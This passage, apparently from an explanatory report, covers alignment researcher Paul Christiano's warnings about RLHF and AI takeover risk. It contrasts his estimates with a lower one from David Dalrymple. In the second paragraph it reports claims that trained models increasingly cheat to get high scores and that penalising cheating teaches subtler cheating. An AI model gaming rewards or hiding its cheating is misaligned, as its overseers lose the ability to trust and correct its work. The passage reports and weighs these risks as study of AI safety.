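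Christiano has become more alarmed since he helped to develop RLHF. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, introduced him to journalists and credited RLHF with making public chatbots possible. Christiano told the journalists that RLHF is "extremely difficult to scale" and will probably break down at some point, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*.

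He went further in public lectures that November. Current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, according to the summary in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He gave about even odds of an AI takeover if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he saw a high risk of a takeover within three years.

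These are Christiano's own judgements, and other experts put the risk far lower. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, told Transformer's readers that in January 2026 he had cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. But Christiano's view makes it hard to cite RLHF's builders in support of the claim that it solved alignment. He now leads the Alignment Research Center, which is developing a theoretical alternative in case today's methods fail. He puts the alternative's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.
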